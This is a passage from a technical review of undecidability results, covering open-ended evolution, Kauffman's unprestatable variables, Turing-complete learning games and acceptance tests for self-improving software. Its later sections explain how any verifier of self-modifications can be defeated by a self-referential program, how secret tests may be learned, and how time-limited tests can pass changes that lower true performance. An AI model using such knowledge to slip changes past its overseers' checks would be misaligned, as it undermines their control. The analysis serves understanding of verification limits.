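One way to avoid this result is to let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be only some of the times at which the system is adapted. The conditions can then hold, but even a counter meets them. If the environment always equals the counter's current number, the counter is adapted at every step, and one can select from these steps a sequence of numbers with ever higher sophistication. No program can list the selected times, as Theorem 21 implies. But the counter is easy to forecast, so the difficulty comes entirely from the selection.

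The other way is to allow an uncomputable environment. The procedure then fails at the third step, because it can't check an output against E(t), and the adaptation times may be truly impossible to list. In that case the undecidability comes from the environment, and the evolving system need not have produced any.

The conclusion about ever-changing behaviour has a related weakness. An adapted behaviour is a program of at most ε bits. If ε is 10, there are at most 2,047 of them, so at least one must recur infinitely often. Their order might be uncomputable, but the system can't keep producing new ones.

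The abstract of the journal version by Hernández-Orozco and colleagues makes the same claims as the preprint. The thesis, which followed a few months later, repeats the theorem and corollary with essentially the same proofs. It also compares adaptation to a program that never halts, arguing that we can observe an organism's extinction but can't know that it will keep surviving. The comparison makes sense for surviving forever, but the formal definition of adaptation at a single time works the other way round. Finding one short program confirms that the system is adapted, but failing to find one is inconclusive while some candidates are still running.

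The thesis's final remarks come close to concluding that computable systems can't meet the conditions. Hernández Orozco writes there that a computable system will not go on evolving non-trivial structures for long unless it receives non-trivial information from elsewhere. Read this way, the mathematics shows that no computable process can steadily build up sophistication, but not that the evolving systems people simulate are undecidable.

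### Chaitin's evolving programs

To show that strong open-ended evolution is possible, the paper offers an example based on metabiology, a theory by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. In this theory, organisms are programs or strings of bits that evolve towards a mathematical goal they can never fully reach.

In one version the goal is the number Ω, the probability that a program chosen by tossing a coin for each bit will halt. The first t bits of Ω are enough to decide which programs of up to t bits halt, so no program can compute them for every t. The evolution runs as follows:

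1. Start with the empty string. Each later organism is a string of bits, read as a binary fraction between 0 and 1.
2. Pick a mutation at random. A mutation is itself a program, which takes the current organism as input and outputs a new one. Each additional bit makes a mutation half as likely.
3. If the new organism is a larger number than the old one but still below Ω, it replaces the old one. Otherwise, pick another mutation.

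For any k, an especially useful short mutation tries to add 1/2ᵏ to the organism. This mutation is a program that runs more and more programs for longer and longer, adding up the probabilities of those that have halted, until the total reaches the proposed new number. If that number is above Ω, the total never reaches it and the mutation runs forever.

Writing down k takes about log₂ k bits, so this mutation has a probability of roughly 1/k and turns up after roughly k draws. Reaching the first t bits of Ω this way takes on the order of t² draws. Chaitin proved a bound of t² times a power of log t. Trying all possible programs, or choosing every n-bit mutation with equal probability, would take exponentially many attempts, while an intelligent designer who always chose the right mutation would need a number of mutations proportional to t. Chaitin regards the result as mathematical support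 for Darwinian evolution.

No computer can run this process, however. When a mutation runs forever, the process has to reject it after a finite time, which requires solving the halting problem. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues replace the random draws with a deterministic search, but the difficulty remains. In their version, the next organism is the program with the longest running time among all halting programs within w mutations of the current one. The number w goes up by one after each failure to improve and returns to 1 after each success. The environment is the busy beaver function, which is also uncomputable. They acknowledge that the evolution rule is uncomputable, so their only example lies outside the class of systems they define at the start.

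They show that the number BB(i) has a busy beaver depth of i, so the successive record running times become steadily more complex. But the organisms are the programs, which are simple by the paper's measures. Suppose that the longest-running program of at most i bits had a much shorter description. Then a program that expanded this description and ran the result would also fit into i bits and would run for longer, a contradiction. The record-holding program is therefore almost incompressible, and its coarse sophistication is at most of order log i. The preprint attributes the growth in complexity to the numbers. The thesis also attributes it to the organisms, in a proof that combines the depth of the number BB(i) with the length of the program that produces it.

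The paper defends the example as a model of nature by comparing the biosphere to a huge parallel computer that constantly approximates solutions to the problem of survival. It adds that mathematicians have approximated Ω in a similar way. But a program that approximates Ω from below is itself a computable system, so its full history can't show strong open-ended evolution.

### How later authors have used the theorem

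Published discussion has mostly accepted the theorem without scrutiny. In *Emergence in artificial life*, Gershenson (2022) accepts undecidability and irreducibility as conditions for open-ended evolution but denies that they are conditions for emergence, which he defines more broadly as information present at one scale but not at another.

In *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2026) describe it as formally proved that open-ended evolution requires undecidability in systems with infinitely many states that never repeat. This led them to look for mechanisms related to undecidability that might promote open-endedness. They ran networks of 100 switches, each of which turns on or off according to the states of a few others, for a million steps and scored each network for repeatedly entering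 and leaving different long-lasting cycles. Ordinary networks scored zero. When the switches were sparsely connected and updated together, the highest scores came from networks that occasionally changed at random between two sets of rules.

These experiments don't test the theorem, because a network of 100 switches has a finite number of states (2¹⁰⁰) and the theorem doesn't cover it. A deterministic network of this size must end up in a single cycle, which scores zero by definition. Random switching lets a network leave its cycle, but it involves no undecidable question. López-Díaz and colleagues present the score as a candidate indicator of one aspect of open-endedness, and call the mechanisms only "undecidability-adjacent".

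An online review of the paper by Hernández-Orozco and colleagues objects that evolution doesn't always favour complexity, since organisms also become simpler, specialise or stay much the same for long periods. The definition allows limited drops in complexity, but it applies to the state of the whole system. A biosphere could become more complex while many of its lineages became simpler, so the objection is stronger against the model's picture of a single adapting organism than against the definition.

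### Other measures of complexity

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues suspect that their result doesn't depend on the three measures they chose. They conjecture (Conjecture 23) that, for any adequate measure, the complexity of a computable sequence cannot grow faster overall than it does along its slowest-growing infinite subsequence. They don't define "adequate" formally, but an adequate measure must at least give random objects low values.

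Charles Bennett's original logical depth is an obvious candidate. At significance level c, the depth of a string x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is less than c bits longer than the shortest program that prints x. Regular strings have low depth because short programs print them quickly. Random strings have low depth because their shortest programs contain them in full and just copy them out.

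The paper points out that an algorithm of Bennett's threatens the conjecture. Given a length n and a time limit T, it produces an n-bit string with a depth of about T. The idea is the same as for the structured string, except that a computable time limit replaces the busy beaver function. With T = 2ⁿ, one can define xₙ as the first n-bit string that no program shorter than n bits prints within 2ⁿ steps. A computer can find xₙ by running every program shorter than n bits for 2ⁿ steps.

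Bennett's algorithm guarantees the depth at a significance level of n − K(T) − O(log n). The authors base their hope for the conjecture on this level, which is uncomputable and varies with T. They suggest that growth at a steady significance level might therefore be unstable, but leave the question to future work, along with the search for a method of listing suitable pairs of n and T.

The choice T = 2ⁿ seems to settle both points, though the paper doesn't consider it. A program for xₙ only needs to contain n and a fixed procedure, so K(xₙ) is at most about 2 log₂ n plus a constant. For any fixed c, once n is large enough, every program for xₙ within c bits of the shortest one has fewer than n bits, and so by the definition of xₙ needs more than 2ⁿ steps. The depth of xₙ at any fixed significance level therefore exceeds 2ⁿ for all large n, and this computable sequence never returns to low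 depth. Theorem 21 depends on every computable sequence repeatedly returning to low complexity, which is false for logical depth. This doesn't prove strong open-ended evolution, because the sequence's depth might still fall sharply after occasional extreme values.

Busy beaver depth, by contrast, barely increases with any running time that a program can calculate. BB(j) grows so fast that a limit of 2ⁿ steps adds at most about as many bits to the depth as it takes to describe n. A string has high depth only if it takes longer to produce than any computable limit of this kind allows, and such strings contain answers to the halting problem. Steady growth by this measure would require a process to keep producing those answers, which no computable process can do. The link between growing complexity and undecidability therefore comes largely from the choice of measure.

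Logical depth is also closer to what a forecaster wants to know, because it concerns ordinary running time. For large enough n, finding xₙ from only the procedure and the number n takes more than 2ⁿ steps. This lower bound is proven, but for a sequence designed to be slow to compute. Nobody has found a similar proven bound for Rule 30. The sequence involves no undecidable question, since a computer can find every string in it.

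## Whether the variables that will matter can be listed in advance

The proofs so far assume that the forecaster can describe every possible outcome and has to work out which ones will happen. Someone who asks whether a blue organism will ever appear in a simulated population, for example, already knows that organisms have a colour and that it can be blue. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and several co-authors argue that this assumption fails for biological evolution. In their view, evolution creates new functions and new ways of living, so nobody can list in advance the variables needed to describe future life. They call such variables "unprestatable".

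### New uses for old parts

In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) observe that physicists choose the variables that describe a system before calculating how it will change. For a gas, these might be pressure, volume and temperature. All the possible combinations of their values make up the system's phase space. The laws of physics then determine a path through this space, or at least the probabilities of different paths.

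Their main example of how evolution differs is the swim bladder, which keeps a fish from sinking or rising. It evolved from the lungs of early fish. Water got into some lungs, leaving a sac that held both air and water, and this sac turned out to be useful for controlling buoyancy. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live in one. Natural selection had favoured the bladder because it helped fish float, not because it could house worms, so Longo and colleagues say that it "enabled" the worm's evolution but did not cause it. Similarly, jaw bones of early vertebrates became the bones of the middle ear. The general argument runs as follows:

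1. Selection acts on whole organisms, and the function of a part is whatever it does that helps the organism survive.
2. Every part also has effects that make no difference to survival now but might in some future environment.
3. Nobody can list these potential uses, because they are indefinite in number, have no natural order and depend on environments that don't exist yet.
4. Functions are the variables that matter in evolution, so nobody can list those variables in advance or write equations for how they will change.

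A changing number of variables is not enough to support this conclusion. When molecules enter or leave a gas, the number of variables changes, but physicists know what properties a new molecule can have. For functions, Longo and colleagues write, "we do not even know what can happen". They add that this rules out probabilities, since nobody could work out the odds for a die without knowing how many faces it has.

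Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, make the same point about tools. An engine block can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers or crack coconuts, and nobody could deduce from its use as a paperweight that it can crack coconuts. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody in 1265 could have used one to short-circuit an electrical connection, and nobody knows what uses people will find for it in the next thousand years.

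### Objections to the argument

Kauffman and Roli also claim that no mathematics based on set theory can model the appearance of new uses. They rely on the axiom of extensionality, which makes two sets identical if and only if they have the same members. Since nobody can establish a final list of a screwdriver's uses, they conclude that the axiom fails for uses, and that numbers and equations therefore fail for them too.

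This is a mistake, because the axiom concerns what makes two sets identical, not whether anyone can tell whether they are. The programs that never halt form a set, even though no procedure can list them all. Kauffman and Roli also point out that an organism and its niche can only be defined in terms of each other. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) suggests domain theory and co-algebra as ways to model these circular systems, and mathematicians can construct both within ordinary set theory. In *A third transition in science?* (2023), Kauffman and Roli describe their argument as "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration".

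The lack of a natural order doesn't prevent anyone from making a list either. A computer can print every string of letters, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. It will eventually print a description of every use that anyone will ever write down, including uses that need new words, because people can spell new words with existing letters. Kauffman and Roli would answer that a string means nothing until someone has the use it describes. They mention Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, which contains every possible book of 410 pages, nearly all of them gibberish. The list of strings is just as unhelpful, because nothing in it marks the entries that will matter.

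The same problem affects a recent application of the idea by Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), who maintain in *Artificial intelligence* that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but still prestatable, whereas some human art is unprestatable. The reason for this difference can't just be that a language model's possible outputs are strings of known symbols, because novels are also strings of known symbols.

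Another objection is that an organism's atoms are always in some physical state, so evolution is a path through a fixed space of physical states. Kauffman and Roli reply that in biology the whole explains its parts. Hearts exist, for example, because organisms with hearts survived. This explanation may be right, but it adds no states to the physical space. *Biocosmology* (2022), which develops Kauffman's ideas further, leaves open whether the obstacle is practical or one of principle.

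Kauffman has taken different positions on this. In discussing Laplace's all-knowing intelligence, Kauffman and Roli say they are "clearly referring to human impossibility". But according to Van der Merwe, in *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman's books deny that even Laplace's intelligence could calculate which functions will emerge. Van der Merwe criticizes this stronger version, in which the "adjacent possible", everything that could come next given what exists now, is part of reality. Something must determine what belongs to it, since Kauffman would presumably exclude some things, such as flying spaghetti monsters. Fixed laws of nature can't do so, because Kauffman holds that evolution is not subject to them. Human intuition can't either, because no one is supposed to be able to foresee the possibilities. If nothing determines what belongs, anything is possible.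 The weaker claim about human knowledge avoids this difficulty and is still a problem for forecasters.

Some forecasts are possible even if the weaker claim is true. Kauffman and Roli argue that approximate theories of evolution are impossible, because nobody can estimate the error without knowing the possible outcomes. Yet Longo and colleagues themselves note that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved very similar eyes, probably because they faced similar constraints. Someone who knew this could reasonably expect eyes to evolve again in another lineage, even without a complete list of future functions.

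### Descriptions as partitions

Palessandro (2026) formulates the question mathematically in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*. Assuming that the space of microscopic states is fixed and fully known, Palessandro asks whether the variables needed to describe the system on a larger scale could still be impossible to state in advance.

A macroscopic description divides microscopic states into blocks and treats all the states in a block as the same. Mathematicians call such a division a partition. For example, a system of two bits has four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The variable "first bit" divides them into {00, 01} and {10, 11}, and the variable "second bit" divides them into {00, 10} and {01, 11}. A description that uses both variables separates all four states.

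Palessandro defines a vocabulary as a numbered list of partitions, each of which a finite procedure can specify from its number. Combining finitely many of them gives a more detailed description. Two properties then correspond to having a list and to knowing which entries will matter:

- **Formal prestatability** means that some vocabulary is rich enough to build every macroscopic description that the problem allows.
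- **Dynamical prestatability** means that, given such a vocabulary, one procedure can determine for every entry whether it will ever become relevant.

Which variables are relevant depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. She chooses one quantity and a number of steps, H, and treats two microscopic states as the same if they lead to the same values of that quantity over the next H steps. A variable is relevant at a given time if she can't make the prediction without it.

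Palessandro proves that both properties hold in every finite deterministic system whose rules are fully specified. A finite set of states has a finite number of partitions (15 for four states, 115,975 for ten), so the vocabulary can include them all. The forecaster can find out which variables will ever be relevant by running the system until it repeats a state and noting which ones she needed. This is infeasible for a system as large as the soup of programs, and Palessandro suggests that such systems may be "operationally unprestatable".

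### Why no vocabulary covers every partition

Suppose that a microscopic state is an infinite sequence of bits. Palessandro shows that no vocabulary can produce every partition of these states, because we can number a vocabulary's terms and their finite combinations 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many partitions to number this way.

A diagonal argument like the one in the halting proof shows that no numbered list can include every partition of an infinite set of states. Let s be one state and s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be an endless series of other, distinct states. Given any numbered list of partitions, we can build a new partition with at most two blocks. It puts sₙ in the same block as s if the nth partition on the list separates them, and in the other block if it doesn't. All remaining states go in the block with s. For every n, the new partition differs from the nth one on whether s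 and sₙ share a block, so it isn't on the list.

Palessandro warns against reading too much into this result, since most of these partitions have no apparent physical meaning. The result also doesn't depend on how the system changes. It holds even for a row of bits that never changes, so it can't explain what is special about evolution.

### A selector and a row of hidden bits

For dynamical prestatability, Palessandro constructs a model in which a complete vocabulary is available from the start. The model works like this:

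1. The bits are g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on. The forecaster wants to predict only g₀, the readout. The others are hidden and never change.
2. At each step, a selector either picks one hidden bit or picks none.
3. If it picks gₙ, the system copies the value of gₙ into the readout. If it picks none, the readout becomes 0.

If the selector is about to pick bit 2, then bit 5, then bit 2 again, a forecaster looking three steps ahead needs to know only g₀, g₂ and g₅. Every description she could need combines finitely many variables of the form "the value of gₙ", so the model is formally prestatable. Whether it is dynamically prestatable depends on the selector.

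Suppose first that the selector counts upward, picking g₁, then g₂, then g₃. A forecaster looking two steps ahead always needs the readout. She also needs g₁ and g₂ at the start, then g₂ and g₃, and so on. The variables she needs keep changing forever, but she can say today that g₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ will matter, because it will set the readout at step one million.

The selector can run a universal computation instead of a counter. It takes a numbered list of all programs and runs program n on the number n for every n, giving each program steps in turn. When program n halts, the selector picks gₙ, and at all other steps it picks nothing. So gₙ will ever matter if and only if program n halts on n. A procedure that could determine this for every n would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

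The question is semi-decidable, like the one about the blue organism. The forecaster can still find out which variables she'll need at step one billion by running the selector for a billion steps.

### What the model captures of Kauffman's claim

Palessandro's model supports Kauffman on one important point. Even someone who knows every possible microscopic state, the exact laws and a complete vocabulary may have no general method for working out which variables will become relevant. The physical objection to Kauffman's argument is therefore not decisive, at least for infinite systems. The difficulty comes from the universal computation, since new variables also keep becoming relevant with the counting selector and cause no difficulty there.

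However, the model starts with a list, and Kauffman and colleagues deny that there is one. To prove their claim in Palessandro's terms, someone would have to define a class of biologically meaningful descriptions and show that no vocabulary covers it. Palessandro's counting argument doesn't do this, because it includes all the meaningless partitions.

The model also contains nothing like a new function. The hidden bits never change, and each matters only when the selector copies it into a readout that the forecaster chose at the outset. In evolution, whether an effect matters depends on an organism and its way of life, both of which may be new. Longo and colleagues would probably reject the whole approach, because they argue that theories of information and computation in the tradition of Claude Shannon and Turing fix the space of possibilities even more strictly than physics does.

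### Organisms that carry their own description

In *Biological arrow of time*, Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic that the theory of computation can describe how life's possibilities expand. They focus on "tangled hierarchies", Douglas Hofstadter's term for systems in which higher and lower levels shape each other. Foraging ants, for example, lay a pheromone trail that then guides them, though no ant contains a description of the trail. A genome, by contrast, contains a compressed description of the organism, and the organism reads and copies the genome.

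Prokopenko and colleagues' main conjecture is that such self-descriptions create a tension between what an organism's code can express and what its environment makes possible. They suggest that major evolutionary transitions, such as the origin of the genetic code and of multicellular life, resolve this tension by creating new ways to encode information. Multicellular life, for instance, lets different cells do things that would interfere with each other in a single cell. Some cyanobacteria form chains in which certain cells capture nitrogen, a process that oxygen disrupts, while others photosynthesize and release oxygen.

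They compare these transitions to a construction of Turing's. An oracle is an imaginary device that instantly answers questions no program can answer in general, such as whether a given program halts. A machine with a halting oracle can decide whether any ordinary program halts, but by the diagonal argument it can't decide this for all machines with the same oracle. That takes a stronger oracle, and machines with the stronger oracle have the same limitation, and so on without end.

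Turing's hierarchy is proven mathematics, but its connection to biology is conjecture. If the comparison were exact, each transition would let organisms answer questions that no program could answer before, and there is no evidence that multicellular organisms can decide the halting problem. The comparison is more plausible if it means only that a new code can express patterns the old one couldn't, but that doesn't require undecidability. Longer genomes can also describe more kinds of organism, and a simple program can list every possible DNA sequence of any length, though not what each would do in a living cell.

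## Undecidability proofs for learning and self-improving systems

### Learning with a fixed list of strategies

A process can raise undecidable questions even if all the variables that describe it are known from the start. Replicator dynamics, a standard model of both evolution and learning, is an example. It describes a large population in which each member follows one of m strategies and members meet in random pairs. A payoff matrix A lists what each strategy earns against each of the others. If xᵢ is the share of the population that follows strategy i, the shares change at the rate

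dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx).

Here (Ax)ᵢ is the average payoff of strategy i against the current population, and xᵀAx is the average payoff of the whole population, so a strategy spreads if it earns more than average. Suppose half the population follows a strategy that currently earns 2 and the other half follows one that earns 1. The average is 1.5, so the better strategy's share grows at a rate of 0.5 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.25 per unit of time. A strategy that nobody follows stays at a share of zero, so the process is not open-ended.

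The same equation describes a player who learns, with xᵢ as the probability of choosing action i. The player shifts probability towards actions that have had high payoffs. Players who learn this way have "no regret", which means their average payoff in the long run is at least as good as that of the best single action in hindsight.

A guarantee that a learner's regret will fall to zero constrains its moment-to-moment play very little. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) proves that, with a suitable payoff matrix, replicator dynamics can approximate essentially any smooth system to any accuracy, for any finite time. It also constructs a game with 11 actions that exactly reproduces Edward Lorenz's three equations from 1963, the best-known example of chaos. In this game, the player's regret falls to zero even though the probabilities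 with which it chooses its actions vary chaotically.

### Building a computer out of a game

Imitating a system for a finite time is not enough for a result about halting, which may happen at any time. In *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022), the same researchers therefore start from equations that simulate a Turing machine forever, and turn them into a game without any approximation. The construction has four steps:

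1. Write each configuration of a universal Turing machine as three whole numbers. One contains the digits on the tape from the head rightwards, another contains the digits to the left, and the last is the internal state. If the head is on a 7, followed by a 4 and a 2, the first number is 7 + 4 × 10 + 2 × 100 = 247.
2. Find differential equations, built only from sums and products, whose solution passes close to each of these triples in turn. Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu showed in 2008 how to do this. It takes 17 variables, including a clock, and products of up to 56 factors.
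3. Project the 17-dimensional space onto the surface of a sphere, which keeps every value bounded.
4. Shift the sphere so that all its coordinates are positive, and turn each product in the equations into a strategy.

The last step works because the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. The growth rate of x₁x₂², for example, is that of x₁ plus twice that of x₂. One can therefore treat each product as a species whose growth rate is a weighted sum of the sizes of all the species. Dividing each size by the total gives the population shares that replicator dynamics describes.

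The simulated machine halts with a given output if and only if the shares enter a corresponding region. Therefore, no program can determine, for every starting population of this game, whether the shares will ever enter that region.

The game may need as many as C(76,18) + 1 strategies, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁷. This is one more than the maximum number of different products of up to 58 factors, given the 18 coordinates after the projection. Andrade and colleagues expect a much smaller game would do, but nobody has found the smallest.

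### Precision, equilibrium and separate steps

The projection onto the sphere comes from *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2021). The paper uses it to refute Moore's 1998 conjecture that no analytic function on a compact space, such as a sphere, can simulate a universal machine with a reasonable encoding. But the projection requires extreme precision. At a distance r from the origin, it shrinks small distances by a factor of about r²/2. If the tape has about 100 digits to the right of the head, r is around 10¹⁰⁰, and two tapes whose numbers differ by 1 end up about 10⁻²⁰⁰ apart. Even with a short tape, the clock makes r at least a billion after a billion steps, so the gap is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

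The last step of the construction changes these distances only by a factor that doesn't depend on the tape or the clock. Long computations therefore require differences between shares that are far too small for any real population. In a population of N members, every share is a multiple of 1/N, so the shares can take only finitely many values. Like Moore's particle, the game has an undecidable future only if its state is infinitely precise. Cardona and colleagues also point out that no system on a compact space can simulate a universal machine robustly.

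Andrade and colleagues conclude that it is also undecidable whether play converges to an equilibrium, a mix of strategies at which nobody can gain by switching, because this is a special case of asking whether the shares reach a region. But a special case of an undecidable question can be easy to decide, and in their game this one is. The clock increases forever, and the projection sends points with ever larger coordinates towards one pole of the sphere, so every simulated run approaches that pole whether or not the machine halts. The pole corresponds to a mix in which every strategy is in use and no share changes, so all strategies earn the same and the mix is an equilibrium. The undecidable question is which small regions the run passes through on the way, and the target region consists of infinitely many separate pieces, at least one for each tick of the clock. A proof that convergence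 is undecidable would need a game in which play converges only if the machine halts.

Replicator dynamics is continuous, whereas learning software runs in discrete steps. The discrete version of replicator dynamics is an algorithm called multiplicative weights. Andrade and colleagues could only bound the gap between the two by a quantity that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For any fixed k, they can choose a step size small enough for the algorithm to simulate every machine whose halting can be decided within k steps. Halting is decidable for those machines, so this result doesn't show that any question about the algorithm is undecidable. They left open whether multiplicative weights can simulate a universal machine.

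### A change that is good only if the test rejects it

In these games the learning rule stays the same throughout. Self-improving software can rewrite its own rules, and developers usually decide which changes to keep with an acceptance test, an automatic procedure that always halts and either approves or rejects a proposed change. It might be a set of software tests, a model trained to predict what people would approve of, or a review by another AI system. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether such a test can always be right.

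These proofs treat an agent as an arbitrary program. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) supports this idealisation. It proves that agents with modules for decisions, execution and memory are Turing-complete when inputs can be arbitrarily long, even if their neural networks calculate with finite precision.

The true score J(p) measures how good program p is, and it may be uncomputable. Changing p into q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). The acceptance test V takes the texts of p and q and either approves or rejects the change. V is sound if it approves only improvements, and complete if it approves every improvement.

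Moser and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that no acceptance test is both sound and complete, even for a very simple score. Let the score J(p) be 1 if the program p outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if p outputs anything else or runs forever. Suppose an acceptance test V is sound and complete.

1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0.
2. Write a program q that obtains its own text, which Kleene's theorem makes possible, and runs V on the pair (p, q).
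3. If V approves the change from p to q, then q outputs 0. If V rejects it, q outputs 1.
4. Suppose V approves. Then J(q) = 0, so V has approved a change that is not an improvement.
5. Suppose V rejects. Then J(q) = 1, so V has rejected an improvement.

V always halts, so one of these must happen, and V is either not sound or not complete.

With p held fixed, the theorem follows almost immediately from Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) derive a similar result the same way in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. The advantage of the direct proof is that it produces a specific program that exploits the test. It also works for any score that depends only on the function a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Earlier work uses the same reduction to argue that no program can decide whether an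 arbitrary AI will ever cause harm.

Although V is wrong about q, anyone can find out what q does by running it. It always halts, only slightly later than V reaches a verdict, and outputs either 0 or 1. A developer could then correct V's verdict on q, but the corrected version would fail on another program, just as a corrected version of H would in the halting proof.

### Searching, tossing coins and keeping secrets

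A developer may need to find only one good change, rather than judge every possible change. Theorem 2 shows that no procedure can always do this either. Suppose a program E produces an endless list of proposed changes to p. A search procedure S would have to read the text of E and always halt, returning an improvement from the list if there is one and "none" otherwise.

To defeat S, Moser and colleagues construct E so that its first proposal is a program q and every later proposal is just p again. When q runs, it runs S on the text of E. If S returns q, then q outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1. There are three possible results, with p again a program that outputs 0:

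- S returns q, which then scores 0 and is not an improvement.
- S returns p, which is not an improvement on itself.
- S returns "none", and so misses q, which scores 1.

S fails in each case, even though it can read the code that produces the proposals.

Allowing the test to toss coins and make occasional mistakes doesn't help. Suppose a randomised test halts whatever the coins show, and approves each improvement with probability at least 2/3 and every other change with probability at most 1/3. For any given p and q, it has only finitely many possible runs, so an ordinary program can go through them all, add up the probabilities of those that end in approval, and approve the change if the total is at least 1/2. This program would be a sound and complete test without randomness, which Theorem 1 rules out.

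Keeping the test secret makes it harder to exploit, because nobody can deliberately write q without knowing V. But q still exists, so V doesn't give the right verdict on every change. A program that observes enough approvals and rejections may also learn to predict the test. If the test changes with experience, then for each state it can reach, some program defeats it.

### Time limits and the six tasks

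These proofs depend on programs that can run for any length of time. With suitable limits, a search procedure can do everything that Theorem 2 rules out, but only for a bounded score. Let the bounded score of a program be 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Theorem 3 of Moser and colleagues also limits the search to B proposals and allows a fixed number of steps for producing each one. The search works like this:

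1. Run p for up to T steps to find its bounded score.
2. Produce the next proposal, or skip it if that takes too long.
3. Run the proposed program for up to T steps. If its bounded score is higher than that of p, return it and stop.
4. After B proposals, return "none".

This procedure always halts and returns only programs with a higher bounded score. If E produces all B proposals in time and at least one has a higher bounded score, the search finds one. The program q can no longer make the procedure fail, because q would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so q's bounded score is 0.

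With a thousand proposals and a limit of a million steps per run, the search takes at most about two billion steps, half to produce the proposals and half to run them. It determines what the programs do by running them, so it is not a shortcut.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment. They assume that the number of rounds and the possible actions and observations are finite, that the agent has a step limit in each round, and that all probabilities and rewards are computable fractions. A program can then calculate the expected reward exactly by going through every possible history. With ten observations and twenty rounds, there may be 10²⁰ histories, so an exact calculation may be far too slow to be useful.

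A bounded score can also be misleading over a series of changes. Suppose there are six tasks, numbered 0 to 5, and the test allows T steps for each. The bounded score counts the tasks a program gets right within the limit, and the true score counts the tasks it gets right eventually. Moser and colleagues describe a chain of programs which, for six tasks, looks like this:

| Program | Right within the limit | Right, but too late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
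|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | None | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 0, 1, 2 | None | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |

Each change makes the program fast on one more task and wrong on another. A test that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all three changes, and the true score falls by half. None of these programs refers to the test or is designed to exploit it. The loss goes undetected only because the slow answers arrive after the time limit.

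If we know that every future version must pass this test, we can forecast that the bounded score will never fall, but we can't infer anything about the true score from this. A longer time limit would expose the problem in this case, so Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit for routine changes and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the program adapted to the schedule of longer evaluations.

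### Changing only after a proof

A test can easily be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by approving everything. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a more useful design that is still sound, in which a program rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what is known about the environment and a utility function, which is typically the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life. The proof searcher generates possible replacement programs and looks for a proof that switching to one of them now gives higher expected utility than continuing with the current code. Once it finds one, the machine runs the replacement, which can rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

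The option of keeping the current code includes the possibility of finding a better replacement later, so a proof that switching now is better also shows that waiting isn't worth it. Schmidhuber therefore calls these changes globally optimal, given the utility function and the axioms. The machine never accepts a bad change as long as the axioms are true, but false axioms could let it prove that a harmful change is useful.

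One of the proof searcher's instructions reads part of the machine's memory and records the contents as a theorem, so the searcher doesn't have to derive everything from the axioms. Schmidhuber includes this instruction partly because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

A machine that relies on proofs must miss infinitely many good changes. Moser and colleagues explain why this is true for any test that approves a change only when there is a proof in a fixed, sound system. For any Turing machine M, let p be a program that runs M and then outputs 1, and let q be a program that outputs 1 immediately. Under the simple score from Theorem 1, both programs score 1 if M halts. If M runs forever, p scores 0, so changing p into q is an improvement.

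A computer can list every change that can be proved to be an improvement by going through all possible proofs in turn. If every improvement had a proof, the computer could use this list to eventually confirm every case in which a machine runs forever, but no procedure can do that. The same contradiction would follow if only finitely many improvements lacked a proof, because someone could add them to the list by hand. So infinitely many improvements have no proof.

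Schmidhuber argues that this restriction needn't worry anyone, because people can't do much either if no proof exists. But people often act on good evidence without a proof. If p waits for Antihydra to halt before it answers, replacing p is almost certainly an improvement, though nobody has proved this. Schmidhuber also argues that Rice's theorem has little relevance for a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime. A more practical problem is that such a machine can't benefit from a proof that takes too long to find.

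The proof searcher tests programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If a suitable program has 20 instructions, each chosen from a set of 10, its share is about 10⁻²⁰, so the search may take around 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber's proof that the search is optimal ignores constant factors like this one. In 2006 he wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that there were no practical implementations yet. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical self-improving systems have since replaced the proofs with statistical tests.

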